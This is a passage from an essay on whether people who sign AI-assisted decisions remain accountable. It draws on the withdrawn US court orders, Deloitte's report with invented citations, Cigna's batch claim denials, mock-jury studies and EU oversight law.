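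A sample has to be fairly large to justify confidence. If a tribunal rereads 100 randomly chosen transcripts and finds no serious omissions in their summaries, the true rate of such omissions could still be as high as about 3%. Home Office caseworkers took 72 minutes to review a transcript without AI. At that pace, the 100 rereadings would take 120 hours, and the tribunal would have to repeat them whenever its supplier changed the model.

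## Whether signing the decision keeps someone accountable

Checking misses some errors, so people will sometimes sign decisions that an assistant's mistake has spoiled. Accountability in Bovens's sense takes more than a signature. For a decision split between a person and an assistant, his definition gives four questions:

1. Can the signer say what the assistant did?
2. Can the signer give reasons from the original material, not only from the assistant's output?
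3. Can someone with access to the record question the signer?
4. Would the signer face consequences in proportion to the control they had?

Suppose the judge dismisses the schoolteacher's appeal after reading only a chronology that omits her correction on page 63. The judge would fail the second question, and a higher court that saw the transcript but not the chronology might wrongly assume the judge had considered and rejected the correction.

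### Two withdrawn court orders

In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew orders in unrelated cases. The orders misquoted state law, referred to people who were not in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. The committee's chair, Senator Chuck Grassley, wrote to ask both judges whether AI was responsible.

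Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search and writing tool, to synthesise public information on the case. His chambers then issued an early draft of the order without the usual reviews. Wingate (2025) blamed "a lapse in human oversight". The defendants asked for a correction, and he replaced the order after three days. He doesn't mention in his letter whether he had read the draft himself.

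Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey said that a law school intern had used ChatGPT, and he called the release of the draft decision "human error", according to Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025). FedScoop reports that the intern had not told Neals and had broken a ban that he had given only verbally. When the decision went out, Neals therefore could not have said what ChatGPT had done.

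Both judges answered for how their chambers reviewed drafts. Wingate wrote that the mistakes came from failing to confirm information and were not errors in "core legal reasoning". Outsiders can hardly test that claim, because American law generally protects judges from being questioned about how they reached a decision.

The consequences were mainly bad publicity and new procedures. The Senate committee could embarrass the judges but had no power to discipline them. Wingate took unspecified action over the clerk's conduct and removed the faulty order from public view so that nobody would cite it, although a copy survives as an exhibit to a later motion. A second clerk now independently reviews every draft in his chambers, and staff attach printed copies of all cited cases. Neals put his ban in writing and added more levels of review.

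The federal courts received interim guidance on AI eleven days after Wingate's order. According to the Administrative Office of the US Courts (2025), people who use AI, and those who approve its use, are accountable for all the work it assists. They are asked to consider whether to disclose that use, but disclosure is not required.

### Deloitte's invented sources

In December 2024 an Australian government department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system that applies penalties to people on welfare. The final report, dated July 2025, cited academic papers that did not exist and a made-up quotation from a court judgment, according to Paoli (2025). A welfare academic noticed errors and alerted a journalist. Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the department, demanded a response from Deloitte the same day the journalist's questions arrived.

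In a letter that September, Deloitte (2025) explained how its staff had used AI. After Deloitte set out the risks, the department had agreed to the use of a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the system's code. Before publication, staff also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, an in-house tool running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. In the letter, Deloitte mentions no agreement to these later uses. The invented sources came from that work, which looked clerical.

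Deloitte changed its explanation under pressure. In September the firm wrote that staff had reviewed the AI's output and missed some errors. In an apology six weeks later, Deloitte (2025) took responsibility for the fact that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". CFO Dive reports that the firm refunded more than A$97,000 of a contract originally worth about A$440,000, which is roughly 22%.

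Once the process began, accountability worked fairly well in this case. The firm could identify what each tool had done, its client had the power to demand answers and money, and the organisation that paid was the one that had chosen the tools and trained the staff. But the process began only because an outsider knew the academic literature well enough to recognise fake references.

### An insurer's batches of denials

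ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna were rejecting claims in batches without opening patients' files. They used a system called PxDx, which is much simpler than a language model. It flags any test or treatment that isn't on Cigna's accepted list for the patient's diagnosis.

According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said the system speeds up payment and never stops anyone from getting care, because the review happens after treatment.

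Patients could appeal, but Cigna estimated that only 5% would. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed the denial of a $350 blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

Several patients sued Cigna in 2023. Their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors did so by approving the denials. A judge in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California disagreed in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plans. He added that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim can't even oversee the algorithm.

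The judge had to assume at this stage that the patients' allegations were true. He dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that covered their treatments. He also ruled that three of them could not challenge PxDx because Cigna had not used it on their insurance claims.

Cigna disputes the main allegations, arguing in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and that its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before signing off. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary. The parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026) shows that by August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and the court had not decided whether the two remaining patients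 could represent everyone affected.

| Question | Withdrawn orders | Deloitte's report | Cigna's denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the signer say what the assistant did? | Neals could not, because the intern had not told him | Yes, after investigating | Probably, since the system only matched codes |
| Could the signer give reasons from the original material? | Not for the invented quotations | Not for the invented sources | Disputed |
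| Who could question the signer? | The parties and a Senate committee | The client and another department | Internal and outside reviewers, then a court |
| What were the consequences? | Publicity, new procedures and action over a clerk | An apology and a refund of about 22% | None that the court had ordered by August 2026 |

### How jurors assign blame

Malpractice cases take years and most end in private settlements, so researchers study blame with mock juries. In a 2025 experiment, more than 1,300 members of the public judged hypothetical lawsuits against radiologists, including one who had missed bleeding on a patient's brain scan. Participants received different information about an AI system that had analysed the same scan, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

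| What participants learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | Over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and how often its all-clear results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up in which 282 people judged cases where the AI flagged the scan but the radiologist missed the bleed. Nearly 75% found the radiologist at fault for reading the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result.

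Some extra blame seems fair, because a radiologist who ignores a correct warning had a better chance to prevent the harm. But jurors judge the decision knowing that the warning was correct, which the radiologist did not know when making it. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a bleed, and the AI flags 18 of them along with 98 patients without one. About five in six of its warnings would be false alarms, so a radiologist who looked carefully and overruled one would usually be right.

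Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, thinks radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with the AI, because disagreeing wrongly will count against them in court. They may order unnecessary follow-up tests instead. Holding the signer liable can therefore encourage the automation bias that the signer is supposed to guard against.

In an earlier experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults about doctors who accepted or rejected a hypothetical AI's treatment advice. Accepting advice to give standard care reduced a doctor's risk of liability, but rejecting advice to depart from standard care did not similarly protect the doctor. These results may not hold everywhere. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) point out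 that in some legal systems doctors are judged by court-appointed experts rather than lay jurors.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it.

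Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies the idea to a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian after failing to classify her correctly. The safety driver had been streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. The driver was at fault for not watching the road, but people are bad at monitoring a mostly reliable machine, and Uber had designed a job that consisted of such monitoring. US crash investigators faulted both the driver's inattention and Uber's poor supervision of its drivers.

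Htin sees the same risk for social workers who use software to predict which children are in danger. People will blame them for ignoring the data if they overrule the software and a child is hurt, or for following the software if it proves biased.

In what Andreas Matthias calls a responsibility gap, nobody can fairly be blamed. In a moral crumple zone, someone is blamed anyway, which hides the gap. The clerk and the intern in the withdrawn orders aren't good examples of a moral crumple zone, because each chose to use the tool and could have checked its output. A tribunal judge would be a much better example if managers had chosen the assistant, kept its instructions secret and allowed ten minutes per file.

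### Why superiors answer for work they did not do

Defenders of the sign-off can reply that institutions have always held people responsible for work done by others. Ministers answer for thousands of decisions by civil servants, audit partners for tests carried out by junior staff, and chief physicians for the work of their departments. If these arrangements are fair, having an AI assistant do most of the work does not by itself excuse the signer.

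Someone can answer for a mistake without taking the blame for it. In 1954 Britain's agriculture minister, Thomas Dugdale, resigned over how officials had handled farmland at Crichel Down. In the debate that followed, the Home Secretary, David Maxwell Fyfe, argued that a minister need not defend wrongful acts that he neither knew about nor approved, but must still explain to Parliament what went wrong. Similarly, a judge could owe the teacher an explanation and a correction without deserving punishment.

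Blaming superiors for other people's mistakes is fairer if the superiors could have reduced the risk. Under German law, for example, an employer is generally liable for harm that an employee wrongfully causes at work, unless it proves that it took proper care in choosing and supervising that employee. *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions* (Mayrhofer, 2025) argues that an organisation's duties of care are harder to identify when people and AI decide together, and that research from outside law can help to define them.

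Four kinds of control make the traditional arrangement fair, and AI changes each of them.

- **Selection.** A partner can ask for a different junior, while a judge usually has to use whatever assistant the court has bought.
- **Training.** A chief physician can correct a trainee and expect improvement. A doctor can often change only the wording of a request to an AI assistant, and its supplier may replace the model without asking.
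- **Supervision.** A superior can question a subordinate, who also has a reputation and perhaps a licence to lose. An assistant can answer questions too, but its explanation may not match what produced the output.
- **Records.** An assistant can keep a complete log of its searches and drafts, which no human clerk does.

The individual signer therefore has less control over an AI assistant than a good manager has over staff, except perhaps through records. Courts, hospitals and firms have more control than the signer because they choose the system, test it and decide how much time people get for checking. The comparison with ministers and partners supports holding these institutions accountable and blaming the signer only for the choices the institution left to them.

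### What the law asks of a human overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, decide not to use or follow that output, and stop the system. Banks explains that the institution using the system must appoint people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties fall on the provider and the institution, so a tribunal that gave its judges no time to check would itself breach them. The proposed delay to the Act's high-risk rules would postpone these duties.

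Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025) argues that Article 14 of the Act presumes almost superhuman abilities and that oversight could become "an empty shell".

Under EU data protection law, whether a decision counts as automated depends on whether a person took a meaningful part in it. EU regulators advised in 2018 that an organisation cannot avoid the restrictions on automated decisions by giving a person a token role. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court applied this approach to Uber, which had dismissed drivers after its software flagged them for fraud. The court found that Uber had not shown its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic.

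In the UK, someone affected by a significant decision that lacked meaningful human involvement can ask for a person to intervene and can contest the result, even if someone signed the decision.

Negligence law covers harm that someone could have prevented with reasonable care. Htin uses a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, under which skipping a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. Suppose a second reading of a brain scan costs $20 and prevents one missed bleed in every 10,000 scans, and a missed bleed causes $1 million of harm. The second reading then prevents an average of $100 of harm per scan, so a hospital that skips it is negligent.

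The formula gives no clear answer when a person cannot check the AI at all, for instance when it detects patterns doctors cannot see. Htin would therefore require the organisation to design a workable role for people and train them on the system's failures. Htin would also require the developer to show that it followed a recognised safety standard. This resembles Green's proposal that agencies prove human oversight works before relying on it. However, negligence law would rarely help the schoolteacher, because judges generally cannot be sued over their rulings.

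### What disclosure and logs add

Disclosure matters first inside an institution, where it lets the person signing a decision ask how AI was used. Neals could not ask his intern how ChatGPT had contributed to the draft because he did not know it had been used. Disclosure also helps the people affected by a decision to challenge it. In *Evans v HMRC*, McNall explained which tasks he had delegated, so the parties could look for mistakes in the summaries and raise them on appeal.

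The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and the institutions that use them must keep the logs for at least six months. An appeal can take longer, so a tribunal that kept its logs for only six months might delete them before a higher court asked for them. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them.

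Logs can also help someone who sues a manufacturer. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new Product Liability Directive. Under the directive, a court must presume that a defect caused the harm if the injured person shows that this is likely and the AI system is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. Htin notes that the developer can use its logs to rebut the presumption. The directive covers harm from defective products, so it could help an injured patient but not someone who lost an asylum appeal.

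Answering the first of the four questions would require a log of the model's version, its instructions, the documents it received and everything it produced. The second question, what the person read, is harder to answer. Software can record how long a file stayed open, and such records exposed Cigna's 1.2-second average. A very short time is strong evidence that nobody read the file, but a long one proves little, since a judge could leave a transcript open without reading it.

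Judges may object that recording their reading would let governments monitor how they think. A tribunal could instead keep the judge's reading private and give both sides the assistant's chronology before the hearing. The schoolteacher could then point out, before the judge decides, that the chronology omits her correction on page 63.
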